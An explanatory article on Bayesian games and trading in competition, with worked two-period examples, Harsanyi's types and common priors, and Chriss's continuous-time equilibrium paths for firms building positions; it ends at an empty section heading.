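# Bayesian games and competitive trading under incomplete information

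## Why a firm's trading cost depends on its rivals

A Bayesian game models strategic behaviour in which at least one player lacks some fact about the others, such as what they want or can do, and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. The economist John Harsanyi introduced such games in 1967–68, and economists have since applied them to problems including auctions and arms control. They also apply to firms that buy the same stock over the same days. Each firm's buying pushes up the price for the others, and none of them knows how much the others intend to buy. Chriss (2025), in *Position building in competition is a game with incomplete information*, calls this situation trading in competition and analyses it with Harsanyi's method. An older, related literature studies "market impact games", the term that *Instabilities in Multi-Asset and Multi-Agent Market Impact Games* (2020) uses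 for two traders who trade at the same time and each try to keep costs down.

A firm here is any market participant that trades the asset during the common period. Typically, firms are portfolio managers who expect a coming event to move a stock in their favour, such as the earnings release used as an example in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Each firm has a target quantity, f, that it wants to hold when the event arrives. Buying it all at once would be expensive, so each firm spreads its orders out. While it does so, the price responds to its rivals' orders as well as its own.

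### Price impact and implementation cost

Price impact is the tendency of trading to move the price against the trader, since buying raises the price and selling lowers it. *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*, by Almgren and Chriss, gave the standard treatment for a single trader, in which price impact has two components that each grow in proportion to the quantity traded.

Temporary impact is the extra amount a buyer pays because many shares are changing hands at that moment. Stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the buyer has to accept more expensive ones. Once trading slows, new offers arrive and the extra cost fades. Permanent impact is the lasting price change caused by all the shares traded so far. Kearns and Shi (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading*,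 call temporary impact "mechanical" and permanent impact "psychological", because heavy buying can change what other people think the stock is worth.

The two-way split is a simplification. Some models instead let each order's effect on the price decay gradually. *Instabilities in Multi-Asset and Multi-Agent Market Impact Games* uses a function that gives this effect at every later moment. If the function never declines, the model reduces to Almgren–Chriss.

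A firm's implementation cost is how much more it pays for its position than it would have paid at the price when trading began. Chriss measures this cost per share, but the totals below are for the whole position.

### Two firms, two periods

Hossain and colleagues use a price rule that is simple enough to work through by hand. In period t every buyer pays

p_t = p_0 + α × (all shares bought so far) + β × (shares bought in period t)

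where p_0 is the starting price, α sets the strength of permanent impact and β that of temporary impact. Both share counts add up the purchases of all firms, and "so far" includes the current period. Let α = 2 and β = 1, with two trading periods and a target of 100 shares per firm. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and have nothing to do with any actual stock.

A firm with no rivals that buys 50 shares in each period pays 2 × 50 + 1 × 50 = 150 above p_0 per share in period 1, or 7,500 in all. By period 2 the total has reached 100 shares, so the price is 2 × 100 + 1 × 50 = 250 above p_0, which adds 12,500 and brings the firm's trading cost to 20,000. The same steps give the other rows of the table, in which the firm and its rival each end with 100 shares.

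| Firm buys first | Rival buys first | Period 1 price above p_0 | Period 2 price above p_0 | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no rival | 150 | 250 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 300 | 500 | 40,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 450 | 450 | 45,000 |
| 62.5 | 50 | 337.5 | 487.5 | 39,375 |
| 58.3 | 58.3 | 350 | 483.3 | 40,556 |

The firm follows the same schedule in the first three rows, but its cost more than doubles. A rival that also follows this schedule adds 20,000 to the firm's cost. If the rival instead buys everything in period 1, the firm's cost rises by another 5,000, because the firm competes with orders for 100 other shares when it buys its first 50 and buys its last 50 after the price has risen.

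### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A trading strategy sets out how much a firm buys and when. With two periods and a fixed target, one number is enough: the first-period purchase, a_i for firm i, since the firm buys the remaining f_i − a_i in period 2. Its cost, with firm j as the rival, is

a_i (α + β)(a_i + a_j) + (f_i − a_i) [α(f_i + f_j) + β(f_i + f_j − a_i − a_j)]

A best response is the strategy that makes this cost as low as possible, given what the rival does. Setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives

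2(α + 2β) a_i = (α + 2β) f_i + (α + β) f_j − (α + 2β) a_j

and dividing through by 2(α + 2β) leaves

a_i = f_i/2 + (r f_j − a_j)/2, where r = (α + β)/(α + 2β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, r is 0.75.

Without a rival, the formula reduces to f_i/2, so the firm splits its order evenly whatever the values of α and β. Permanent impact raises its cost but doesn't change its schedule. Chriss (2024), in *Optimal position-building strategies in competition*, makes the corresponding point about the Almgren–Chriss model, where permanent impact affects a trader's best schedule only when someone else is buying too.

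A larger rival target f_j gives the firm a reason to buy early, before the rival's orders raise the price, but a larger first-period purchase a_j by the rival gives it a reason to wait, because period 1 is then more crowded. If the rival's target is 100 shares, the firm's best response is to buy more than half its own shares in period 1 as long as the rival buys fewer than 75 in that period. Buying d shares more or fewer than the best response adds (α + 2β)d² to the firm's cost, which is 4d² here.

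So a firm facing a rival that splits evenly should buy 62.5 shares first, which lowers its cost by 625 to 39,375. The rival, still splitting evenly, now pays 41,250, so it has reason to change its own split. Its best reply to 62.5 is 56.25, the best reply to that is 59.4, and the next is 57.8. These replies converge to 58.3, the solution of a = 50 + (75 − a)/2.

Two firms that each buy 58.3 shares first are in a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Each firm pays 40,556. A firm that went back to an even split while its rival stayed at 58.3 would pay 40,833.

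If both firms had split evenly, each would have paid less, 40,000. But neither will choose an even split on its own, because playing 58.3 costs a firm less than playing 50 whether its rival plays 50 or 58.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. The outcome depends on the firms being unable to make a binding agreement, which is what game theorists mean by a non-cooperative game.

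The loss in the example is only 1.4 per cent of the joint bill, but it grows with the number of firms. Ten firms with targets of 100 would each buy about 70.5 shares first and pay roughly 8.4 per cent more than if all had split their orders evenly. Hossain and colleagues study this gap, known as the price of anarchy, which compares the total outcome in equilibrium with the best total the players could reach together. They prove that it has no upper limit in general, using a case where one trader buys while the other sells. For firms that only buy and have fixed targets, they find an upper limit that rises with the number of firms, the number of periods and the weight of permanent impact.

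How early the firms buy depends on the balance between the two kinds of impact. If α = 0, so that no impact lasts, r falls to 0.5 and each firm splits its purchases evenly. If β = 0, r rises to 1 and each firm buys two thirds of its shares first. Temporary impact gives traders a reason to avoid one another, as Kearns and Shi put it, and permanent impact gives them a reason to trade before their rivals. In the literature, the impact coefficient κ measures the strength of permanent impact relative to temporary impact. Chriss's 2024 paper sets the boundary between the two regimes at κ = 1.

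Values of κ may not be comparable across papers, because definitions of permanent impact differ. In the example, α/β is 2. Kearns and Shi count only shares bought in earlier periods as permanent impact, so the same prices have κ = 2/3 under their convention. When κ = 2 under that convention, two firms that cannot sell and each want 10 shares over five periods both buy everything at the start.

When the targets differ, the two best-response equations together give

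a_i = [(2 − r) f_i + (2r − 1) f_j]/3

A firm that wants no shares can therefore profit from knowing that a rival has to buy. Suppose firm i wants 100 shares and firm j wants none. Firm j still buys 16.7 shares in period 1 and sells them in period 2, which earns it 1,111 and raises firm i's cost from 20,000 to 21,389. *A two-player price impact game* (Voß, 2019) uses a continuous-time model and finds that a player may either exploit its competitor's target in a similar way or help the competitor by taking the other side of its trades, depending on the ratio of temporary to permanent impact.

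### What the firms had to know

In every calculation above, each firm knew the other's target. The best-response formula depends on that target, f_j, so a firm that has the wrong f_j gets the wrong answer. If the rival wants 300 shares and splits them evenly, the firm's best first purchase is 87.5 shares. A firm that believes the rival wants 100, also split evenly, buys 62.5 and pays 2,500 more than necessary.

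Each firm also needs to know what its rival believes about it, even when it knows the rival's target. Suppose both targets are 100 and firm 1 knows it, but firm 2 wrongly believes that firm 1 wants 300 and that both firms know this. Firm 2 will then buy 91.7 shares first instead of 58.3. If firm 1 is aware of the mistake, its best first purchase drops to 41.7.

Game theorists handle this with the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chriss traces the term to the philosopher David Lewis and its formal definition to the game theorist Robert Aumann in the 1970s. A game has complete information when every player's targets, options and payoffs are common knowledge, and incomplete information when at least one player lacks some of that knowledge. Firms can have complete information without seeing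 each other's orders, as in the example, where they choose their first purchases without seeing the rival's.

The assumption is easy to miss. As Chriss points out, Nash's 1951 paper relies on it without stating it, and so does Chriss's earlier work on trading. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, noticed the problem but set it aside as "too vast and too difficult".

This assumption is hard to defend in trading. Firms have good reason to hide their targets, as firm j's profit of 1,111 suggests. They may also disagree about κ or use different models of price impact. Some firms can sell short (sell shares they do not own) and others cannot, and a rival may not know which kind it faces. In a passage Chriss quotes, Aumann raised the more basic doubt that Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows the others' strategies, which is a restrictive assumption.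 Harsanyi dealt with this missing knowledge by replacing the unknown rival with a set of possible rivals, called types, each with a probability.

Researchers have four kinds of evidence on how firms trade without this knowledge. Theorists derive exact equilibria, but only for the price rule and beliefs they assume. Simulations can drop some of those assumptions and let programmed traders learn from the prices they face. In laboratory experiments, researchers assign the private information, so they know what each participant knew, but the stakes are small and the markets simple. In real markets the stakes are real, but the data seldom include firms' targets and beliefs, so researchers have to infer them from orders and prices.

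## How a Bayesian game turns ignorance about rivals into types

In the two-period example, if firm 1 doesn't know its rival's target, f_2, it has to estimate both f_2 and firm 2's estimate of f_1. Firm 2 has the same problem, so firm 1 also has to consider what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about f_2, and this chain of beliefs has no obvious end.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and blamed the endless sequence for the theory's slow progress up to then. In the example, substituting each firm's best response into the other's again and again gives

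a_1 = f_1/2 + A/8 − B/16 + C/32 − …

Here A is the target that firm 1 expects firm 2 to have, B is the target that firm 1 expects firm 2 to attribute to firm 1, and C is what firm 1 expects firm 2 to think A is. Each further level counts half as much as the one before, so the sum converges. If every target is 100, the sum is 58.3, the equilibrium purchase under complete information.

The best response here uses only the average of each belief, but in most games a player needs a whole probability distribution at every level, so a second-order expectation is a distribution over distributions. In a market with ten firms, each firm also has to form 9 first-order expectations, 81 second-order ones and 729 third-order ones. Aumann had solved the technical problem of defining distributions over distributions, but Harsanyi still judged models of this kind "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

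Von Neumann and Morgenstern had put the problem aside. Harsanyi encountered it in a 1962 paper on bargaining and again as an adviser on nuclear disarmament. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists as consultants, from 1965 to 1969 according to Chriss and from 1966 to 1968 according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. They worked through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting company whose principals included Morgenstern. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to slow the growth of their stockpiles, but each needed assurance that the other would do the same. In his Nobel lecture, *Games with Incomplete Information*, as quoted by Chriss, Harsanyi (1994) recalled that each side knew its own aims and military strength fairly well but "may be rather poorly informed" about the other's. The arms talks can't have been the only source of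 his solution, since he presented a first version at a Princeton conference in April 1965.

### Reducing every unknown to payoffs

Harsanyi began by sorting what a player may not know into three categories. The first is the physical outcome of everyone's choices, which in trading means how far the firms' orders will move the price. The second is how much another player values an outcome. For example, a firm may not know its rival's target or tolerance for risk. The third is which strategies are open to another player. A rival may lack the capital for a large early purchase, or its rules may forbid short selling.

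He then showed that all three amount to ignorance about payoffs. The price response and the target both enter a firm's cost directly, so a firm that doesn't know them doesn't know the cost function. For strategies, Harsanyi treated a player who cannot use a strategy as one who could use it but would suffer an enormous loss by doing so, since the two behave identically. A firm that doesn't know whether a rival can sell short can therefore ask whether short selling would ruin the rival.

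The boundaries between the categories depend partly on how the game is described. In Harsanyi's example, an army doesn't know how many guns its enemy has. If an enemy strategy is defined as firing a given percentage of its guns, the army knows the enemy's options but not the damage they would do. But if it is defined as firing a given number of guns, the army doesn't know which strategies the enemy has.

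The same method covers doubt about what a rival knows. Suppose firm 1 wonders whether firm 2 has learned a company's earnings before their release. An informed firm can follow the plan "buy early if earnings are good, otherwise wait", but an uninformed firm cannot. Firm 1 is therefore unsure which strategies firm 2 has, and the loss device turns this into uncertainty about payoffs.

Harsanyi removes facts that no player knows by averaging over them. If no firm knows the strength of permanent impact, α, and all of them think 1 and 3 are equally likely, each can use 2 in the two-period example because its cost rises linearly with α. This leaves only the information that some players have and others lack.

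### Types and the common prior

Harsanyi represented this private information as a type. A type is one possible version of a player, and it fixes both the player's payoffs and its beliefs about the others. In his example, two companies compete on price, and each company's type consists of its production costs, financial resources and the amount it knows about its competitor. Two versions of a company with identical costs are different types if one knows more about the competitor than the other.

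Each player knows its own type and the possible types of the other players, but not which types they actually have. Chriss follows the version of the theory in the Nobel lecture because the 1967 version has some unnecessary complications. He cites a 2004 commentary by the economist Roger Myerson on this point. In both versions, the players also share a common prior, which is a probability distribution over all combinations of types and is common knowledge.

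For two firms, the common prior is a matrix with a row for each type of firm 1 and a column for each type of firm 2. Suppose that each firm wants either no shares or 200, and that their targets tend to agree because both firms read the same research. The prior might then be

| | Firm 2 wants 0 | Firm 2 wants 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 wants 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 wants 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The four entries add up to 1. Before it learns anything, firm 1 puts the probability that firm 2 wants 200 shares at 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Once it learns its own target, it can rule out one row and use Bayes' rule on the other. If p_km is the entry in row k and column m, then

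probability that firm 2 is type m, given that firm 1 is type k = p_km / (sum of row k)

If firm 1 wants 200 shares, it therefore assigns a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to its rival also wanting 200. If firm 1 wants none, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to its rival wanting 200. Firm 2 calculates its probabilities the same way, using the columns.

The matrix also determines what each firm thinks the other believes. A firm that wants 200 assigns probability 0.8 to facing a rival that also wants 200, and that rival would assign probability 0.8 to facing a large buyer. The firm assigns the remaining 0.2 to facing a rival that wants nothing, and that rival would assign only 0.2 to facing a large buyer. Third-order and higher beliefs can be calculated the same way, so four numbers replace the endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs.

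These beliefs affect how the firms trade. At the example's prices, a firm that wants 200 shares buys 114.1 of them in period 1, and a firm with no target buys 2.6 to resell. If all four entries were 0.25, so that a firm could infer nothing about its rival's target from its own, the purchases would be 108.3 and 8.3. When targets tend to agree, a large buyer expects to compete with another large buyer, so it buys more in period 1. A firm with no target expects its rival to have none either, so it has little to gain from buying early to resell.

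### The opening move by chance

The last part of the construction is a lottery, which picks one cell of the matrix by chance before anyone trades. Each firm learns only its own type from the result, then chooses its strategy. Harsanyi wrote G for the original game, in which the firms do not know one another's payoffs, and G* for the new game with the lottery.

The lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information. Harsanyi uses "incomplete information" for ignorance of the rules of the game, including payoffs and available strategies, and "imperfect information" for ignorance of moves that players or chance have already made. A firm in G has incomplete information. In G* it knows all the rules, including the odds of the lottery, but it hasn't seen the whole result. G* is therefore a game with complete but imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

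The change is legitimate only if it leaves every firm's decision the same. Harsanyi required the two games to have the same strategies, types and payoffs, and each type's beliefs in G to equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives in G*. He also assumed that a player treats its own estimate of a probability exactly as it would treat known odds of the same size, so it has no reason to act differently in G*. Some sets of beliefs cannot come from one prior, and the construction fails for them.

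This lottery is hypothetical. Harsanyi offered a more natural picture, in which a social process selects the players from populations whose members have different attributes. The prior then gives the probability that an outside observer would assign to each possible selection if the observer had exactly the information that all the players share.

The economist Reinhard Selten suggested another version to Harsanyi, in which every type is a separate player. All of them choose strategies, and chance then picks one type of each firm to take part. If firm 1 has one type and firm 2 has two, the game has three players. Some of these players are fictitious, since only two firms exist, but nobody has to imagine a firm that exists before it knows its type.

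### One plan for each type

A strategy in a Bayesian game gives one plan for each type of the player. If firm 2 wants either 0 or 200 shares, its strategy is a pair of numbers: what it buys in period 1 if it has no target, and what it buys if it wants 200. Firm 2 knows its own target but has to plan for both, because firm 1 doesn't know it and chooses its own purchase with both possibilities in mind. To predict firm 1's purchase, firm 2 must therefore work out what its other type would have done, as lecture notes from Ohio State point out.

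For type k of firm 1, the expected cost is

sum over m of (probability of type m, given type k) × (cost when firm 1 follows its plan for k and firm 2 follows its plan for m)

The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if no type of either firm can lower its expected cost by changing its plan while every other plan stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery, so Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one exists when the numbers of players, types and actions are finite, although the players may have to choose at random among their actions. That result does not cover the two-period game, where a firm can buy any quantity, but the equilibrium there is easy to find directly.

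A firm could make its plans before it learns its type, by minimising its average cost over all its types, or wait until it knows its type and minimise the expected cost of that type alone. Both methods give the same plans. Kellogg's *DECS 452 Week 4*, a set of business-school teaching notes, gives the example of a company called Dragon that may be weak or strong. Dragon chooses a "half-strategy" for each case before looking at a "card" that tells it which case applies. If it had a better half-strategy for the strong case, it could combine that with the same weak half and improve the whole. The best complete strategy must therefore contain the best plan for each type, except a type with probability zero, whose plan doesn't affect the average.

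### A hidden target in the two-period game

This example uses the same prices as the first, with α = 2 and β = 1. Firm 1 wants 100 shares, and both firms know it. Firm 2 wants either 0 or 200 shares, with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. The prior matrix has a single row, with 0.5 in each of its two columns.

Firm 1 uses its earlier best-response formula, with averages in place of firm 2's target and first purchase. The average target is 100, so

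a_1 = 50 + (75 − average of firm 2's two possible purchases)/2

Firm 2 knows both targets, so each of its types uses the ordinary formula:

with no target, a_2 = (75 − a_1)/2

with a target of 200, a_2 = 100 + (75 − a_1)/2

The average of these two purchases is 50 + (75 − a_1)/2, which is what a rival with a target of 100 would buy. Firm 1 therefore faces the same equation as in the complete-information game between two firms that each want 100 shares, and it buys 58.3 shares first. Firm 2 buys 8.3 if it has no target and 108.3 if it wants 200.

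The table compares this with the outcome when firm 2's target is common knowledge, which follows from the earlier formula for unequal targets. The row with a known target of 0 is the earlier case of a firm that buys only to resell.

| Firm 2's target | Known to firm 1? | Firm 1 buys first | Firm 2 buys first | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 58.3 | 8.3 | 21,389 | −278 |
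| 0 | yes | 41.7 | 16.7 | 21,389 | −1,111 |
| 200 | no | 58.3 | 108.3 | 59,722 | 121,389 |
| 200 | yes | 75 | 100 | 57,500 | 125,000 |
| average | no | | | 40,556 | 60,556 |
| average | yes | | | 39,444 | 61,944 |

A negative cost is a profit. Firm 1 pays 40,556 on average, the same as against a rival known to want 100. For any given purchase by firm 1, its cost rises linearly with firm 2's target and first purchase, so only their averages matter. If the price rule were not linear, the spread between 0 and 200 could matter too.

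#### What firm 1 loses

Firm 1 would pay 1,111 less on average if firm 2's target were common knowledge. The entire difference comes from the case in which firm 2 wants 200, which occurs half the time. In that case firm 1 pays 59,722, which is 2,222 more than the 57,500 it would pay under common knowledge.

Against a rival with no target, two effects cancel out. Firm 1 loses 625 by buying 12.5 shares more than its best reply to firm 2's purchase of 8.3 shares, but it saves 625 because firm 2 buys only 8.3 shares ahead of it instead of 16.7. Against the large rival, both effects are losses. Firm 1 loses 625 by buying 12.5 shares fewer than its best reply, and another 1,597 because the rival buys 8.3 more shares in period 1 than it would if firm 1 knew its target.

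The gain from information also depends on whether firm 2 knows that firm 1 has it. Suppose firm 1 secretly discovers firm 2's target, while firm 2 still expects firm 1 to buy 58.3 shares in period 1. Firm 1 then buys 45.8 shares in period 1 if firm 2 has no target and 70.8 if firm 2 wants 200, and saves 625 in either case. Firm 1 saves more on average, 1,111, if the target is common knowledge, but the effect of disclosure depends on the target. If firm 2 wants 200 and knows that firm 1 has discovered this, it buys less in period 1, which helps firm 1. If firm 2 has no target, it buys more, so firm 1 would do better to keep its discovery secret.

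#### What firm 2 gains

If firm 2 wants 200 shares, hiding its target saves it 3,611, or about 3 per cent of its cost. Firm 1 doesn't know that a large order is coming, so it buys 58.3 shares in period 1 instead of 75 and postpones 16.7 to period 2. Each postponed share lowers the period 1 price by 3, because it removes both kinds of impact, but raises the period 2 price by only 1, because total purchases by then are unchanged. If firm 2 kept buying 100 shares in each period, it would save 5,000 in period 1 and pay 1,667 more in period 2, a net gain of 3,333. It gains another 278 by moving 8.3 of its own shares into the cheaper first period.

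If firm 2 has no target, hiding that fact costs it money. Since it buys only to resell, it wants the price to rise as much as possible between the periods. When firm 1 knows that it has no large competitor, it waits until period 2 to buy 58.3 of its 100 shares, and the price rises by 66.7. When it fears a large competitor, it buys 58.3 of the 100 in period 1, and the price rises by only 33.3. Firm 2 then earns half as much per share on half as many shares, so its profit falls from 1,111 to 278.

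#### Before and after firm 2 learns its target

Firm 2 therefore prefers secrecy if it has a target, but would rather tell firm 1 if it has none. Before it learns its target, it would choose secrecy, because its average cost is 60,556 with secrecy and 61,944 without. Harsanyi warned that a theorist who looks only at a player's average over all its types can reach conclusions that make little sense, since the player already knows its type when it acts.

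Simply announcing that it had no target wouldn't help firm 2, because a large buyer would also like firm 1 to believe that. If firm 1 did believe it and bought only 41.7 shares first, the large buyer's cost would fall even further. But if firm 2 could prove that it had no target, it would do so, and firm 1 would then take silence as a sign that firm 2 wanted 200 shares. The equilibrium with a hidden target therefore requires that firm 2 can't prove what it wants.

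It also assumes that firm 1 commits to its whole schedule in advance. If firm 1 could see the period 1 price, it could work out whether firm 2 had bought 8.3 or 108.3 shares. With only two periods that knowledge would not help, because firm 1 has to buy its remaining 41.7 shares in period 2 whatever it learns. With more periods firm 1 could change its plans, and firm 2 would have a reason to disguise its early orders.

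A type can include trading restrictions as well as a target. Suppose both firms know that firm 2 cannot sell if it has no target. Harsanyi's device represents this restriction by giving the type with no target a very large payoff penalty for any sale. That type buys nothing, because it would have to resell whatever it bought. Firm 1 therefore no longer expects firm 2 to buy ahead of it when firm 2 has no target, and it raises its first purchase from 58.3 to 60.7 shares. The large type responds by reducing its first purchase from 108.3 to 107.1 shares.

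### Where the prior comes from

The even odds in this example are an assumption. In some games the prior follows from the rules. Chriss gives the example of poker, where a player's type includes the cards in its hand. In a version with two private cards each, a fair shuffle makes all 1,326 possible hands equally likely. The chance that an opponent holds a pair of aces is 6 in 1,326, or 0.45 per cent. A player who holds one ace can use Bayes' rule to lower this to 3 in 1,225, or 0.24 per cent. Everyone at the table can do the same calculation and knows that the others can too.

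Even in poker, the deck gives the odds only for a player's cards. As Chriss points out, the player's type could also include how aggressive they are and how often they bluff.

A trading firm's target depends on its research, its investors' money and its managers' opinions, and no part of its type comes from a shuffle of cards. Chriss describes the forces behind the target as economic, political and psychological. To estimate a rival's target, a firm might start from the amounts that similar funds bought before past earnings releases. But another firm could use different records, or read the same records differently, and neither has to tell the other its estimate. Harsanyi's outside observer doesn't solve this problem, because the firms may share too little knowledge for the observer to derive any particular odds. Chriss uses a common prior but concedes that the assumption, which economists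 dispute in general, is arguably least plausible in this kind of situation.

If both firms put the probability that firm 2 wants 200 shares at one quarter, firm 1 buys 50 shares in period 1, and if they put it at three quarters, it buys 66.7. A mistake about the odds can cost little, however. If both firms plan on even odds when the true probability is three quarters, firm 1 buys 6.25 shares fewer in period 1 than it should, given what firm 2 does, and pays an extra 156 on an average bill of about 50,000.

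## Building a position when rivals' plans are known

In the two-period game, each firm chooses only the size of its first purchase. A firm that trades over several days can also speed up, slow down, buy more than it needs or sell some of what it has bought. Chriss models this in continuous time under complete information.

Trading starts at time 0 and ends at time 1. A firm's strategy is a path s(t), the number of shares it holds at time t, with s(0) = 0 and s(1) = f. The slope of the path, ṡ, is the rate at which the firm buys, and is negative when the firm sells. The rate of change of ṡ is s̈. Firms choose their paths before trading starts and keep to them.

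### The cost of a path

Firm 1's implementation cost against firm 2 is

∫₀¹ [(ṡ1 + ṡ2) ṡ1 + κ(s1 + s2) ṡ1] dt

In a short interval dt, firm 1 buys ṡ1 dt shares, and each term of its cost multiplies that quantity by part of the price. The factor ṡ1 + ṡ2 is temporary impact, and κ(s1 + s2) is permanent impact. Chriss sets the strength of temporary impact to 1, which changes the units of cost but not the cheapest path.

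The κ s1 ṡ1 part of this cost integrates to κf1²/2 for every path, because the integral depends only on where the path starts and ends. A firm with no rival therefore buys at a constant rate whatever the value of κ, as in the two-period game. With a rival, the cost also includes κ s2 ṡ1, whose integral depends on when the firm buys.

### The two-firm equilibrium

Suppose firm 1 considers buying one more share at time t. Leaving out the constant part, the extra cost is

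2ṡ1 + ṡ2 + κs2

The 2 is there because the extra share costs ṡ1 + ṡ2 and also raises the price of the other shares that firm 1 is buying at that moment. If this extra cost were higher at one time than at another, firm 1 could save money by moving some purchases to the cheaper time. On the best path it must therefore be constant, so its rate of change is zero:

2s̈1 + s̈2 + κṡ2 = 0

Firm 2 has the same condition with the subscripts swapped. Adding the two conditions gives 3(s̈1 + s̈2) + κ(ṡ1 + ṡ2) = 0, so the combined rate of buying falls exponentially at rate κ/3. Subtracting them gives (s̈1 − s̈2) − κ(ṡ1 − ṡ2) = 0, so the gap between the two rates grows exponentially at rate κ. The start and end points then fix both paths:

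s1 + s2 = (f1 + f2)(1 − e^(−κt/3))/(1 − e^(−κ/3))

s1 − s2 = (f1 − f2)(e^(κt) − 1)/(e^κ − 1)

Firm 1's path is half the sum of these two expressions, and firm 2's is half their difference.

If the targets are equal, the second expression is zero and both firms follow the same path. Halfway through, each holds 1/(1 + e^(−κ/6)) of its target. This share is close to 50 per cent when κ is near zero, 62 per cent when κ = 3 and 84 per cent when κ = 10. Chriss describes equal firms as trading in a straight line, but the formula gives a straight line only in the limit as κ approaches zero.

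The two-period example corresponds to κ = 2 here. Under its price rule, each buyer pays the full permanent impact of the current period's purchases, whereas a firm buying steadily through the period would pay half of it on average. The other half therefore acts as extra temporary impact. At κ = 2 each firm holds 58.3 per cent of its target halfway through trading, as in the two-period equilibrium.

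Buying early is still wasteful for the two firms together. Total permanent impact is the same whatever they do, so they would pay least if both bought at a constant rate. When κ = 3, they pay 3.3 per cent more in equilibrium, and as κ grows the excess approaches one third.

### When a small firm overbuys

A firm with the smaller target may buy more than it wants and sell the surplus to its larger rival. The simplest case is a rival that buys at a constant rate and doesn't react. Firm 1's best path is then

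s1 = (f1 + κf2/4)t − (κf2/4)t²

Its rate of buying falls steadily and turns negative before the end if κf2/f1 is greater than 4. In equilibrium, where the rival does react, firm 1 resells if

f2/f1 > (R + 1)/(R − 1), where R = 3e^κ/(1 + e^(κ/3) + e^(2κ/3))

The table shows how many times larger the rival's target has to be.

| κ | Rival buys at a constant rate | Rival plays its equilibrium path |
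|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Suppose κ = 3, firm 1 wants 100 shares and firm 2 wants 500. Firm 1 holds 150 shares halfway through the trading period and peaks at 164 about two thirds of the way through, then sells 64 while firm 2 is still buying. Firm 2 knows this will happen but can't prevent it. If it bought faster at the start, it would pay more in temporary impact, and if it waited, it would buy more of its shares after prices had risen.

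As κ becomes very large, each firm buys half of the combined target almost immediately. Firm 1 then holds three times its own target and sells the surplus at the very end, a shape Chriss calls a "bucket". Firm 2 has then bought only 60 per cent of its target and buys the rest at the end, a shape Chriss calls a "barbell".

### More than two firms

Chriss's first paper solves the case of many firms with equal targets, and Chriss (2024), in *Competitive equilibria in trading*, extends this to any number of firms with any targets. Adding and subtracting the firms' conditions, as before, gives

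s_i = f̄(1 − e^(−ct))/(1 − e^(−c)) + (f_i − f̄)(e^(κt) − 1)/(e^κ − 1), where c = κ(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of firms and f̄ is their average target. When firms have equal targets, they buy earlier the more of them there are. With κ = 3, each firm holds 62 per cent of its target halfway through the trading period if there are two firms, 77 per cent if there are ten, and close to 82 per cent if there are very many. They never overbuy, because no firm is large enough relative to the others for them to sell to it.

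Chriss shows that a firm needs to know how many rivals it has, as well as how many shares they want in total. Suppose a firm wants 1,000 shares, its rivals want 10,000 in total, and κ = 3. Against ten rivals that want 1,000 each, the firm holds 777 shares halfway through the trading period. Against one rival that wants all 10,000, it holds about 2,600.

A firm's mistake about the number of its rivals affects both the firm and its rivals. In Chriss's example, κ is 25, firm 1 wants one unit of stock, and firm 2 wants five. Firm 1 knows that others will buy five units but may wrongly think that five small firms are buying them. Firm 2 doesn't know whether firm 1 has made this mistake. The table gives firm 2's cost.

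| | Firm 2 assumes firm 1 is right | Firm 2 assumes firm 1 is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 is right | 600 | 658 |
| Firm 1 is mistaken | 518 | 460 |

Firm 2 pays less when firm 1 is mistaken, because firm 1 then doesn't overbuy. If the two cases are equally likely, each of firm 2's plans costs 559 on average, and Chriss favours the plan that assumes firm 1 is right because its cost varies less. A plan halfway between the two would cost less, about 545 on average. It is the best reply to the average of firm 1's two possible paths, and firm 2's expected cost depends only on that average.

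The number of firms also matters to a company with several trading desks that want the same stock. Chriss finds that companies that combine their orders naively generally don't benefit and sometimes lose, while those that do so strategically generally gain. For example, suppose κ = 3 and three desks each want 100 shares, two of them in the same company. If those two desks plan together and the third doesn't know, the company's cost is 2.5 per cent lower than if they had traded separately. If the third desk does know, it faces a single rival twice its size and overbuys, which makes the company's cost 1.7 per cent higher than if its desks had traded separately.

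### Limits on trading

Many firms cannot follow these paths because of rules on what they may trade. Chriss (2024), in *Position-building in competition with real-world constraints*, handles such rules by turning the game into a quadratic programming problem, in which a computer minimises a quadratic cost subject to linear limits. The paper writes each path as a Fourier series, a sum of waves, so that a list of numbers can represent the whole path. Hossain and colleagues prove that the game still has exactly one equilibrium under any convex limits, meaning limits where the average of any two permitted schedules is also permitted. A cap on the shares bought per day is one example.

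If no firm has a negative target, a ban on short selling makes no difference in the equilibria above, because no firm's position falls below zero. A small firm that overbuys sells only shares it owns. The ban can matter when a rival departs from equilibrium. Chriss finds that the best reply to a rival that buys most of its shares early may start with a short sale, which the firm reverses once the rival has slowed down. This result assumes that everyone trades at one price, so a seller collects the premium created by the rival's heavy buying. In a real order book, a seller gets that premium only if the rival accepts its offers.

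A ban on all selling has a larger effect. In the example with targets of 100 and 500, firm 1 can no longer resell, so it buys its 100 shares in the first half of the period and stops. After that, firm 2 buys at a constant rate. The ban raises firm 1's cost by 31 per cent and lowers firm 2's by 5 per cent.

### Computing an equilibrium

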